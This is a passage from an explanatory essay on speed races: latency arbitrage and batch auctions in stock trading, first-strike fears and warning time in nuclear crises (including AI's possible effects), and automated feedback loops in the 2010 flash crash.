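The trading firm Mosaic Finance complained that some rivals went further and deliberately sent malformed message fragments. It tried the technique itself over ten trading sessions in April and May 2024. According to Global Trading's *Eurex denies getting swamped by "corrupted" messages as HFT dispute escalates*, Mosaic says that a lead of 3.2 nanoseconds, in which light travels about a metre, raised how often it came first from 7 to 28 per cent of attempts. Eurex disputes Mosaic's claims, and Mosaic, which puts its lost revenue at €75 million a year, has a financial interest in the dispute. But one would expect such a result when firms are so evenly matched that almost any lead is decisive.

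### Races on the London Stock Exchange

Ordinary trading records leave out failed attempts to trade, so they don't show who lost a race. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill were able to study the losers because Britain's financial regulator required the London Stock Exchange to hand over all the messages traders had sent it and its replies. The data covered 43 trading days in autumn 2015 and about 2.2 billion messages, including orders that arrived too late and failed attempts to cancel.

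Aquilina and colleagues counted a race when at least two participants acted on the same share at the same price, and at least one succeeded and at least one failed. The participants could all be trying to trade, or some could be trying to trade while others tried to cancel orders. Their messages had to arrive within 500 microseconds (millionths of a second) of each other, and close enough together that the second sender could not have been reacting to the first.

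The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Coincidence cannot explain that number. Even if the whole day had been as busy as its busiest half-hour, two suitable messages would have arrived that close together by chance only about 13 times a day.

The winner's lead over the first loser was most often between 5 and 10 microseconds, and the median lead was 46 microseconds. In about 4 per cent of races, the loser's message reached the exchange first, but small random differences in processing put the winner's ahead. Races took up 0.043 seconds of the trading day for the average FTSE 100 share but accounted for 22 per cent of trading volume. An average race was worth about £2, and about one in five was unprofitable.

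Six firms accounted for 82 per cent of the wins and 87 per cent of the losses in these races. This fits the model, in which evenly matched rivals win some races and lose others.

Traders trying to take a quote won about 90 per cent of races, and traders trying to cancel one won about 10 per cent. The average London race had only 3.3 participants, so a quote's owner as fast as its rivals should have cancelled in time in about a third of races. The 10 per cent matches the model's figure for ten equally fast firms only by coincidence. Races had an average of 0.4 cancellation messages in the first 500 microseconds, so in at least 60 per cent of them nobody tried to cancel that soon. Most owners were apparently too slow to take part. Firms outside the top six won few races but had posted 58 per cent, by value, of the quotes that others took in races.

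Being fast did not protect a firm's own quotes from sniping, though. Two of the top six firms posted many quotes as well as sniping, while the other four took about five times as much liquidity in races as they provided. Trades in which one of those four took a quote from one of the two made up 17 per cent of all race volume.

Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending latency arbitrage would lower the cost of trading immediately by 17 per cent. They divided the profits from races by the value of all other trading, which gave 0.53 basis points (hundredths of a per cent), and compared this with an average spread of just over 3 basis points. The estimate assumes that market makers would pass on the whole saving to investors. If the results hold for stock markets worldwide, races are worth about $5 billion a year, or between $2.3 billion and $8.4 billion depending on how close together messages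 must be to count as a race. All of these figures are based on nine weeks of trading at one exchange.

### Batch auctions

Budish and colleagues proposed that exchanges stop trading continuously and hold frequent batch auctions instead. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then executes them together at a single price. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that orders arriving in the same interval count as simultaneous, so a trader gains nothing by being first within that interval.

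Suppose one firm reacts faster than another by a time δ, and the exchange holds an auction at intervals of τ. The lead matters only if news arrives so late in the interval that the faster firm makes the next auction and the slower firm misses it. This window has length δ, so the lead matters in a fraction δ/τ of cases. A firm with a lead of 100 microseconds wins every race against the other in continuous trading, but with an auction every tenth of a second, its lead matters only once in 1,000 times.

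If both firms then become ten times faster, the lead shrinks to 10 microseconds and matters once in 10,000 times. The exchange's interval is like a fixed delay that holds up everyone instead of only the defender, so an equal gain in speed makes the remaining difference between the firms matter less.

An auction also protects owners who miss the deadline. If nine snipers want the 1,000 shares on offer at £10.01, they have to compete on price instead of speed, and their bids push the price up towards the new value of £10.05. The owner then sells at close to what the shares are worth.

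Batch auctions also have drawbacks. *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026) points to the forced wait and traders' uncertainty about whether their orders will execute. Prices go stale when the interval between auctions is long, and some sniping persists when it is short, so the best length is somewhere in between. According to *Optimal Rebate Design* (2025), Jusselin and colleagues looked for the best length using data from the exchange group Euronext and concluded that auctions often outperform continuous trading.

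From 2014 until 23 March 2020, the Taiwan Stock Exchange matched orders in auctions held every five seconds. It then switched to continuous trading (*Taipei Times*, 2020). In *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021) found that adverse selection, the loss market makers suffer by trading with faster or better-informed parties, rose substantially after the switch. A fall in other trading costs offset only part of the increase.

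Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) compared Taiwan with Hong Kong and reached the opposite conclusion, crediting Taiwan's switch to continuous trading with narrower spreads, more stable prices and higher volume. Citadel Securities is a leading high-frequency trader, so it has an interest in continuous markets. Higher volume is also a doubtful benefit if latency arbitrage produced it, as Indriawan and colleagues think likely. The switch came during the pandemic's market turmoil, so comparisons with the months before it are unreliable. Taiwan's auctions had also been five seconds apart, so the switch spared traders a much longer wait than it would have if auctions had been held every tenth of a second.

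In Europe, several exchanges run periodic auctions alongside their continuous order books. These auctions gained market share quickly after new trading rules took effect in January 2018. In April 2026, the European Union's markets regulator, ESMA, reported that continuous trading on public order books declined between 2022 and 2025, while frequent batch auctions and some other forms of trading grew. Some traders evidently prefer auctions. But snipers can still trade against outdated quotes in the continuous books, so Europe's experience does not show what would happen if a whole market switched to auctions.

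Exchanges have little reason to make that switch, because they sell fast connections and data to the firms that race. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) notes that Budish and colleagues say this income is why established exchanges have not adopted the remedy.

### Speed bumps

A speed bump is a short delay that an exchange adds to incoming orders. *Citadel Securities LLC versus U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission* (Rosenbaum, 2026), a federal appeals court ruling, describes the best-known one, which belongs to the American exchange IEX. Every order there passes through a 38-mile coil of fibre-optic cable, which takes 350 microseconds. Messages take between 185 and 341 microseconds to travel between the exchanges' data centres in New Jersey, so the coil adds about as much delay as trading at a somewhat more distant exchange would.

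If the sniper's order and the owner's cancellation are both delayed by 350 microseconds, they still arrive in the same sequence, so the delay alone does not protect the owner. IEX's own software provides the protection by monitoring prices on other exchanges and canceling or repricing the owner's quotes when a change looks imminent. Because the software is not subject to the delay, it can often finish while the sniper's order is still in the coil.

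IEX recently extended this system to options, contracts that give the right to buy or sell a share at a set price. American exchanges list about 11,000 shares but about 1.5 million options. When the price of one share moves, a market maker may have to update hundreds or thousands of quotes, whereas a sniper can profit by reaching just one. The market maker therefore has far more work to do in the same time, and speeding up both sides' computers equally does not change that ratio.

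Citadel Securities asked the court to overturn approval of the options exchange by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, but the court refused on 29 May 2026. The ruling settles whether the system is lawful, but it is weak evidence that the system works. The judges deferred to the regulator's expertise and did not require more quantitative data, according to *Notice & Comment*, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*. IEX had argued that the number of options market makers had fallen and that their spreads had almost doubled in ten years. Sniping could have contributed to both trends, but so could many other changes in the market.

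The delay applies to every order, but it also helps some traders and hurts others. Bloomberg Government's *Citadel Loses Challenge to SEC Approval of New Options Exchange* says the regulator acknowledged that the delay directly benefits some market makers over other participants. The options exchange opened on 2 October 2026, so there is little evidence yet about its effect on spreads. On IEX's share exchange, protection from sniping has attracted steady business since the exchange opened in 2016, but it had only a little over 4 per cent of American share trading in the third quarter of 2026, according to OCC (2026), the company that clears American options trades.

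### Lower costs from automation

High-frequency traders can point out that investors pay much less to trade than when people shouted orders across a trading floor, and Aquilina and colleagues agree that automation has lowered trading costs overall. But most of the fall seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before the race moved from milliseconds to microseconds. The large savings from replacing clerks with computers don't show that making fast computers slightly faster saves investors anything. An exchange that holds ten auctions a second is also fully automated, so it could keep most of the earlier savings.

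The remaining cost is small for most people, though large investors have more reason to care about it. Half a basis point on a £100,000 trade is £5, and Aquilina and colleagues say that ordinary households need not worry about it when they plan their savings.

### How far the comparison with conflict goes

The arithmetic of a market maker's standing quote applies wherever several rivals can exploit the same exposed position. When a software maker discloses a flaw, an organisation that runs the program is in the same position as a market maker with an outdated quote. At least six groups of attackers exploited the BeyondTrust flaw soon after its disclosure. If six groups target one organisation, and all seven parties are equally likely to finish first, the organisation has a one-in-seven chance of patching in time, however fast they all are.

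Cyberattacks differ from this kind of trading because the first attacker does not use up the prize. A second group can enter through the same flaw and steal the same files, so losing to one attacker does less to spare the organisation from losing to others. A market maker also chooses to post quotes, earns a spread for the risk and can withdraw when the market becomes too dangerous. The organisation earns nothing for its exposure, and, just as a state cannot withdraw its territory, a hospital cannot switch off its computers whenever somebody finds a flaw.

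Trading firms also know roughly how much they stand to win. The market price shows within seconds what an outdated quote was worth, and no firm would spend £1,000 to win a £2 race that happened only once. States have no such price. A government may overestimate what it would gain by acting first, or destroy what it hoped to win.

Losses in trading are also small and frequent. A firm that loses one race can win the next, and its luck averages out over hundreds of races a day. It can cover a 90 per cent chance of losing £2 by slightly widening its spread. The same odds are far more serious in a war, where the loser may not get another chance.

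Above all, a market has a rule-maker. Every order passes through the exchange's computers, so the exchange can impose an interval or a delay that no firm can escape by being faster, and it can halt trading altogether. After Mosaic's complaint, Eurex changed how it counts messages towards its limits, which amounted to a ban on the disputed technique, according to sources cited in Global Trading's *Eurex's frames-to-packet switch amounts to a CST ban, sources say*. Hostile states have no such rule-maker. They could agree to slow down, but each would have to trust or verify that the other had done so.

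## When each side fears being struck first: nuclear crises and warning time

In a crisis between two nuclear-armed states, each must guess whether the other is about to attack. If striking first would limit the damage, a government that wants peace may attack because it fears that its rival will, and the rival may have the same fear.

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether such fears could drive two rational opponents into a war neither wanted. His version of the argument in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980) begins with a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects to be shot.

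### When striking first pays

Suppose that a state suffers 40 units of damage if it strikes first, because the rival hits back with whatever it has left, and 50 if it is struck first. If neither side strikes, neither suffers any damage. A state that thinks its rival will strike with probability p expects 50p units of damage if it waits and 40 if it strikes. Striking is better only if p is greater than 40/50, or 0.8. In general, if striking first leads to damage a and being struck first leads to damage b, striking is better when p exceeds a/b.

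Suppose both sides acquire faster missiles, which can destroy many of the other's weapons and commanders before they can react. If the loss from being struck first rises to 100, the threshold falls to 40/100, or 0.4. It may fall further, because a state that strikes first also suffers less retaliation. If this lowers a from 40 to 20, the threshold is 0.2. Neither state has become stronger relative to the other, but each now has reason to attack on a weaker suspicion than before.

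The rule is a special case of a formula of Schelling's, in which a state compares the loss from attacking a rival that would have held back with the added loss from waiting for a rival that attacks. Striking is better when the odds of being attacked exceed the first loss divided by the second. In the original example, the loss from a needless attack is 40, and waiting for a real attack loses 10 more than striking would have. The odds must therefore exceed 4 to 1, which is again a probability of 0.8.

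### How one side's fear raises the other's

Schelling found that fear of attack need not build on itself between fully rational opponents. In his example, each side values peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, a simultaneous attack at 0 and being surprised at −0.5, so striking is the better choice only if the chance of being attacked exceeds 50 per cent. If both know that each has a 20 per cent chance of attacking irrationally, neither has reason to strike, and each can see that the other has no reason either, so their fear doesn't grow. If the chance is 80 per cent, it is high enough to make both attack at once, without any added fear of the other's fear.

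That result depends on each side knowing how the other sees the situation. Suppose instead that each government thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its rival will attack whatever happens. If the rival doesn't intend to, there is a 20 per cent chance that it is nervous, meaning that it puts its own risk of being attacked at 50 per cent. With a threshold of 0.8, a nervous rival still waits, so p is 0.3 and neither side strikes out of fear. With a threshold of 0.4, a nervous rival strikes, and p rises to 0.3 + (0.7 × 0.2), or 0.44. This exceeds the threshold, so a calm government should now strike too. Its rival can work this out, and then has even more reason to attack.

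Errors in warning systems can have a similar effect. A system can miss a real attack or report one that isn't happening, and with the same equipment, reducing one error increases the other. A more fearful government will tolerate more false alarms, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. The rival sees that danger and lowers its own standard of evidence.

For example, let each side's risk of attacking by mistake be 2 per cent plus half the risk it sees in the other. Both risks settle at 4 per cent. If shorter warning makes both sides jumpier, so that each adds nine tenths of the other's risk instead of half, the risks settle at 20 per cent each. Schelling concluded from this kind of reasoning that a state may be safer if it visibly reduces its own ability to attack by surprise, or even pays to improve its enemy's warning system.

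### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats the decision as a single choice between striking and waiting, but a government can usually wait ten minutes and look again. Waiting is valuable when better information is on its way, but a short response window removes that option. Applying the rule also requires knowing the costs, but leaders have to estimate a, b and p, and they can be badly wrong about all three.

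The rule also ignores the possibility of a deal. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, a war would cost each of them 15, and each has an even chance of winning. Each expects 50 − 15, or 35, from fighting, so both prefer any division that gives each of them more than 35. If whoever strikes first wins 60 per cent of the time, each expects 45 from striking first, and the range of acceptable deals shrinks from 30 units to 10. At 70 per cent, each expects 55, and no division of 100 can give both sides that much. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* concludes that first-strike advantages are rarely large enough to rule out every deal. Smaller advantages can still contribute to wars that start for other reasons, because they leave less room for compromise.

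### Why surviving forces make waiting safe

Suppose each state has 100 missiles in silos, could do the other intolerable harm with 20, and can destroy 90 of the other's in a surprise attack. The victim would have 10 left, too few to do intolerable harm. The attacker may therefore hope to survive the war, so a is much lower than b and both sides have reason to hurry.

If each side also has 50 missiles on submarines that the other cannot find, the victim is left with 60. The attacker then suffers almost as much as if it had waited to be attacked. With a at 95 and b at 100, the threshold is 0.95, so striking makes sense only if a government is almost certain it will be attacked. Cutting the missiles' flight time from 30 minutes to 5 would change little, because the attacker still could not find the submarines.

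Crisis stability between nuclear powers usually rests on each side's ability to retaliate after being struck first. Equal arsenals do not ensure this ability. Schelling distinguished a balance in which either side can destroy the other from one in which both can do so no matter who strikes first, and considered only the second stable.

Retaliation requires more than surviving weapons. Someone with authority must also survive to order it, and the order must reach the submarines. A state with invulnerable submarines may therefore still fear a sudden attack on its leaders or communications.

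### Launch on warning

A state that doubts whether its missiles would survive can plan to fire them after detecting an attack but before it lands, a policy called launch on warning. This protects the missiles, but it forces leaders to act on sensor data alone, and they cannot recall a ballistic missile after launch.

The United States has long been able to launch on warning, but an official said in 1997 that it did not rely on doing so and kept enough forces to retaliate after an attack. China appears to be moving towards a launch-on-warning policy, an assessment the Pentagon repeated in its December 2025 report on the Chinese military. Analysts link the change to American missile defences and long-range precision weapons, which make it less certain that Chinese missiles would survive a first strike.

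A missile from a Russian silo takes about half an hour to reach the United States. Bruce Blair, a former American missile-launch officer, wrote that warning crews have three minutes to give a first assessment. The Union of Concerned Scientists has put the time from a president's decision to the launch of land-based missiles at up to five minutes. Together these figures give a rough timeline:

| Minutes after launch | Event |
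|---|---|
| 0 | Missiles leave their silos |
| About 1 | Satellites detect the heat of the engines |
| About 4 | Warning crews give their first assessment |
| 4 to 25 | Officers reach the president and explain the options, and the president decides |
| 25 | Last moment to order a launch before the warheads arrive |
| About 30 | The first warheads land |

People therefore have at most 21 minutes, and the president has only part of that. Robert Gates, who worked on the White House's national security staff in the 1970s and later ran the CIA, put the president's decision time at three to seven minutes. Missiles from submarines close to the coast could arrive sooner, and Ronald Reagan recalled in a memoir that those on Soviet submarines off the East Coast could have hit the White House within six or eight minutes.

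Because some steps take a fixed time, faster missiles cut into the time for thinking first. If the flight took 15 minutes instead of 30 and nothing else changed, the 21 minutes for thinking would shrink to 6. If detection, assessment and launch also became twice as fast, ten and a half minutes would remain, but waking a president and explaining what the sensors had detected would still take as long as before.

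### Two false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at the American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post for nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations directly and established in about six minutes that none of them had detected a missile. Simulated attack data meant for tests and exercises had got into the live system.

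Gates described a false alarm in which Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, received a call in the middle of the night reporting about 220 missiles. Brzezinski decided to wait for confirmation before waking Carter. A second call raised the number to 2,200, and a third reported that other warning systems showed nothing. These calls may have come during a false alarm in June 1980 caused by a faulty computer chip. Gates's account is often linked to the November alarm, but that one happened in the morning, US time.

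On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He later explained that a real attack would hardly have begun with five missiles, that the satellite system was new and that the ground radars had not confirmed the launch. He was far from certain, and told the BBC that he did not know he was right until 23 minutes had passed and nothing had landed. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames.

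In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) thinks that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the warning system. Some specialists on the Soviet system are less sure, because Petrov's superiors would probably have wanted radar confirmation before acting. In both accounts, the Soviet Union needed enough time for someone to doubt the first report.

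In both 1979 and 1983, people used the time to look for evidence from a second, independent source. In 1979 they could get it by contacting the stations, but in 1983 they had to wait because ground radar cannot see a distant missile until it climbs above the horizon. Faster computers cannot shorten that wait. If missiles were launched from much closer, the deadline for a decision could pass before anyone finished checking.

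### How AI could shorten or lengthen the time

AI could make weapons easier to find. Horowitz describes how drones might watch the trucks that carry mobile missiles, while software combines reports from many sensors quickly enough to follow each truck almost continuously. At sea, sensor networks in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could detect submarines heading for the open ocean.

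The speed of a strike matters a great deal against a mobile launcher. After half an hour, a truck that moves at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of its last known position, an area of about 1,250 square kilometres. If the weapon arrives in 5 minutes, the area is only about 35 square kilometres. Making the strike six times as fast cuts the area by a factor of 36. Better software can't make the truck much faster, so equal access to AI would help the attacker more in this case.

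But an attacker would have to find nearly every launcher at once. Even with an independent 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 20 launchers, it would destroy all of them only 36 per cent of the time. Horowitz adds that the owner would be hiding the launchers and that the attacker would lose time passing on their positions. Submarines are even harder to track, because small underwater drones have little power and signals travel poorly through water. For now, then, a government's fear that a successful first strike has become possible may be a greater danger than such a strike itself.

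Conventional war could also become so fast that a government fears losing its leaders or its army before it can make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. *When Speed Kills*, a 2019 article by Horowitz, considered how faster operations and reduced human control might affect stability in a crisis. The 2026 article argues that fear of fast conventional war could push states towards launch on warning, or towards giving commanders advance authority to fire. The danger is greater when nuclear and conventional forces share communications, because an attack on one may look like an attack on the other.

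A cyber attack on command links creates the same difficulty without an explosion. A government that finds an intruder in its nuclear communications may not know whether the intruder is spying or preparing to block a launch order. If it suspects the latter, b rises, because waiting could mean losing all ability to retaliate.

AI could also give leaders more time. Software that recognises a launch sooner, or compares satellite and radar data faster, leaves more of the half-hour for people to decide. In the timeline above, cutting the first assessment from three minutes to one would add only two minutes for deliberation, but that is about a third of Gates's upper figure for the president's decision.

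However, the software has to be reliable enough to justify the trust officers place in it. Horowitz points out that developers would have to train it on simulated attacks, because there is no dataset of real ones, and that an enemy might feed it false data. Officers could lose the scepticism that Petrov showed if they trust the software too much, or ignore a correct report that an alarm was false if they trust it too little.

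Horowitz argues that the outcome depends mainly on how confident a state is that its forces would survive a first strike. A state that is sure it can retaliate has little reason to accept unreliable automation to gain a few minutes, while a state that fears losing everything may take the risk. This agrees with the a/b rule, although Horowitz acknowledges that there is not yet enough evidence to test the argument.

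The United States appears to have been cautious so far about nuclear uses of AI. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) report that the Pentagon is giving these uses lower priority than planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, although it is also using AI to help protect nuclear command networks from cyber attack. They see modest progress towards agreement among nuclear powers that people should control the use of nuclear weapons.

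### Automated retaliation

The Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, in case an attack killed its leaders. By most accounts, the system would look for signs of a nuclear attack and try to contact the high command. If nobody answered, it would pass launch authority to lower-ranking officers. Experts disagree about exactly how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed.

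Such a system could make a crisis safer. Leaders who know that retaliation will follow even if they die have less reason to fire on an uncertain warning, and an attacker cannot hope to escape retaliation by killing them. In the rule, this raises the attacker's a. But if the system might also fire by mistake, the rival's estimate of p rises too, which gives the rival more reason to strike.

A state could also use automation to make its threats more credible. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe when the state making it would be destroyed in return. Schelling showed that such a threat can be credible if the final decision is partly outside the threatening state's control, for example because a crisis might escalate by accident. A machine that fires when an enemy crosses a line would take the decision away from a leader who might lose their nerve.

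In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested this idea in an experiment with British members of parliament and the general public. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in which Russia threatened a nuclear attack on NATO countries, including Britain, if they came to Estonia's aid. When Russia had automated the threat, participants found it more credible and were more willing to back down.

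The finding is a warning that governments may be tempted to build such systems, but survey answers are weak evidence of what a cabinet would do. Participants also learned from the scenario that the threat was automated, whereas a real government would have to convince its enemy that the machine existed and that nobody could switch it off. The government would itself face the risk of a false alarm.

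### How often fear of attack has caused war

In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter examined 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 and judged only three to be pre-emptive, with the attacker acting mainly because it expected to be attacked very soon. They were the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. Even in those cases, Reiter found other motives.

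Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, found a much higher figure, about 29 per cent of 79 major wars from 1816 to 1997. But that figure includes preventive wars, in which a state attacks because it expects to be weaker in a few years. Lindley counted wars in which a state content with the existing order attacked one that wanted to change it, and he could not tell from his data how soon the attacker expected to be attacked. The two results are therefore compatible, because warning time matters to a state that expects an imminent attack but hardly at all to one that is worried about the next decade.

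These wars are hard to classify in any case, because governments nearly always describe their own attacks as defensive, as an essay from the Carnegie Council observes. Still, Reiter's small number suggests that leaders are more reluctant to strike than a simple reading of Schelling implies. One reason is that firing first can hurt a government politically. On the morning of 6 October 1973, Israel's leaders knew that Egypt and Syria were about to attack, and the chief of staff wanted to bomb first. Golda Meir, the prime minister, refused, partly because she feared losing American support. In the rule, that fear is part of the variable a.

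Defenders of the theory reply that governments aware of the danger may avoid it by building forces that can survive an attack or by backing down early, so the danger may be real even if it has caused few wars. They add that fear of a first strike can reduce the room for a deal, and so contribute to a war that historians attribute to something else. And none of the wars in Reiter's list involved a nuclear attack with half an hour's warning. The record is good evidence that leaders who have days or hours seldom strike out of fear, but weaker evidence about leaders who have minutes.

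### The dispute over 1914

The First World War is the most important and most disputed case on Reiter's list. Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive*, argues that European leaders believed a lead of one to three days in mobilising could decide the war. Joseph Joffre, the French commander, warned that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day of delay. Some Russian leaders hoped to mobilise in secret and feared that Germany or Austria would do the same. The German plan also required capturing the Belgian fortress of Liège before its defenders could prepare.

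These beliefs greatly exaggerated the advantage of moving first. Van Evera calculates that the powers usually detected each other's secret preparations within 6 to 18 hours and responded within a day or two, so moving first gained them at most two to four days. Russia ordered full mobilisation at 6 p.m. on 30 July. Germany had reliable confirmation before noon the next day and ordered its own preliminary measures at 1 p.m. Machine guns and barbed wire had also made defending much easier than attacking, so a few days mattered less than leaders thought.

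The French general Ferdinand Foch wrongly claimed that faster guns favour the attacker even when both sides have them. If 2,000 attackers face 1,000 defenders, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute when everyone fires once a minute, and 10,000 more when everyone fires ten times a minute. But the ratio is two to one in both cases, and Foch left out the trenches, which sheltered defenders while attackers crossed open ground.

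Other scholars doubt that haste caused the war. In *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), Marc Trachtenberg questions whether military timetables overwhelmed diplomacy, and notes how little attention governments gave to the terms of a possible settlement. Dale Copeland argues that Germany wanted a war before Russia became too strong, and that the order in which the armies mobilised was therefore a distraction. Bethmann Hollweg, the German chancellor in 1914, later admitted that the war had been preventive "in a certain sense".

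Van Evera's own evidence is mixed. Erich von Falkenhayn, the Prussian war minister, seemed content for Germany to mobilise two or three days after Russia, because Germany would still finish sooner. The explanations are still compatible. Fear of Russia's future strength may explain why Germany accepted the risk of war, while the rush to mobilise explains why diplomats had so little time in the final days. If Copeland is right, more time would probably only have delayed the war.

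### Which states lose most

Losing some warning time is more dangerous for a state that is next to its enemy and has only a few missiles at known bases than for one with many submarines at sea, a large territory and distant enemies.

The a/b rule gives a less obvious reason why vulnerable states lose most. Suppose a strong state's forces would survive any attack and a weak state's would not. The weak state would lose 90 by striking first, because the strong state would still retaliate, and 100 by being struck first. Its threshold is therefore 0.9, so it has little reason to attack. The strong state would lose only 20 by striking first, because it would destroy most of the weak state's weapons, and 50 by being struck first, so its threshold is 0.4. The weak state's vulnerability gives the strong state more reason to attack. Knowing this, the weak state may disperse its weapons, delegate the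 authority to use them or adopt launch on warning, all of which raise the risk of a mistake.

India and Pakistan share a border, and a ballistic missile from one may reach the other's cities in five to ten minutes. Detection, assessment and launch alone take about nine minutes by the American figures above. Launch on warning is therefore hardly practical for either country, however good its computers are. Each has to rely on weapons that can survive an attack, or on decisions made before an attack begins.

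Pakistan is probably more exposed than India. It has a smaller territory, with less room to move its launchers, and unlike India it has no ballistic missile submarines. India has a declared policy of not using nuclear weapons first, but Pakistan has not ruled out doing so, mainly because India's conventional forces are stronger. Horowitz names Pakistan and North Korea as states that might be more tempted than others by automation.

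Two recent events show how little time a government can have to assess an incoming missile. On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile, which flew for about seven minutes and crashed in Pakistan. Pakistan did not retaliate, and India admitted the error two days later. In May 2025, during four days of fighting, India struck the Nur Khan air base near Pakistan's military headquarters. Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, later said the armed forces had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Sanaullah is a politician and had reason to stress the danger, but no government could consult a second sensor, let alone its ministers, in that time.

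Pakistan could wait in both cases because it did not have to launch before the missile landed. Both countries are also thought to keep many of their warheads apart from their missiles in peacetime. Assembling these weapons takes time, which keeps either side from launching them in a panic. The delay offers less protection in a long crisis, when each government has reason to assemble its weapons early in case it gets no chance later.

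## When automated systems react to each other before anyone can step in: market crashes

If one trading program's sale lowers a price far enough, a second program sells to limit its owner's losses, which lowers the price again and makes a third program sell. Each program may do what its owner intended, yet together they can cause a crash before anyone works out what is happening.

### How a loop grows

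The damage depends mainly on how large each round of sales is compared with the one before. Suppose every $10 million of sales lowers a price by 0.02 per cent, and every fall of 0.02 per cent triggers another $8 million of sales. The ratio between rounds, λ, is then 0.8, so a first sale of $10 million leads to sales of $8 million, then $6.4 million, and so on. When λ is below 1, a first sale of V leads to total sales of V/(1 − λ), or $50 million in this example.

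If each fall of 0.02 per cent triggers $12 million of sales instead, the ratio is 1.2. The rounds then grow until buyers step in, the sellers run out or somebody halts trading. Suppose a supervisor needs five minutes to recognise the problem and order a halt. By then, the programs have sold this much:

| Length of a round | Rounds in five minutes | Total sold, ratio 0.8 | Total sold, ratio 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
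| 60 seconds | 5 | $34 million | $74 million |
| 30 seconds | 10 | $45 million | $260 million |
| 15 seconds | 20 | $49 million | $1,867 million |

At a ratio of 1.2, making the rounds four times as fast raises average sales per minute of human delay from $15 million to $373 million, 25 times as much. If the supervisor also became four times as fast, there would again be only five rounds, and the gains would cancel. At a ratio of 0.8, faster rounds make the damage happen sooner, but the total stays below $50 million however long the supervisor takes.

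### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares dropped nearly 1,000 points in minutes and then recovered most of the loss. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, investigated together. Their report begins with a large sale of E-minis, futures on the S&P 500 index that trade only in Chicago. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, quote its account at length, and FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* covers the worst seconds. In New York time, the main events were these:

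| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund company starts selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:32 to 2:41 | Fast trading firms and others buy the first contracts |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | Fast firms sell about 2,000 contracts to reduce their holdings, and prices fall faster |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | Fast firms trade over 27,000 contracts, mostly with each other, and the price drops 1.7 per cent |
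| 2:45:28 | The exchange pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon begins to recover |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds take place at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 prices |
| 3:08 | E-minis are nearly back to their earlier level |

The fund company had set its program to sell at 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. This rule works well if high volume means many people want to buy. But the fast firms were passing the same contracts back and forth, which the official report compared to a game of hot potato. They traded 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading in those seconds, but ended up holding only about 200 more than they started with. If resales raise the volume from 10,000 contracts a minute to 30,000, the program goes from selling 900 a minute to selling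 2,700, although nobody new wants to buy.

Meanwhile, buyers withdrew, and orders to buy E-minis fell from about $6 billion at the start of the day to $58 million when the exchange paused trading. The exchange's software was set to pause trading when a chain of automatic sell orders would otherwise push the E-mini's price down by more than 6 index points. During the pause, traders could enter, change and cancel orders, but no trades took place. An auction then set a single price for the restart.

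The five-second pause was too short for a supervisor to investigate anything, but it probably helped because it gave other programs time to enter buy orders while no sale could trigger another. It covered only the futures, and many individual shares kept falling after 2:45. Many firms had programmed their systems to stop trading after a sharp price move so that staff could check whether the prices were real. Each firm had good reason to do this, but these firms were also the usual buyers, so when many stopped at once, almost nobody was left to buy the shares that others were trying to sell.

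### What the fast traders did

Kirilenko and colleagues used the exchange's confidential records of E-mini trades, covering more than 15,000 accounts over four days. They identified accounts that bought and sold all day while holding few contracts, and classed the 16 busiest of these as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers. They then compared how each group behaved during the crash with how it had behaved over the previous three days.

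The high-frequency traders tended to buy during seconds when the price rose and sell during seconds when it fell. They continued to do so in the crash, although their share of trading volume fell from 34 per cent to 29 per cent. The market makers normally bought as prices fell, but they changed their pattern during the crash.

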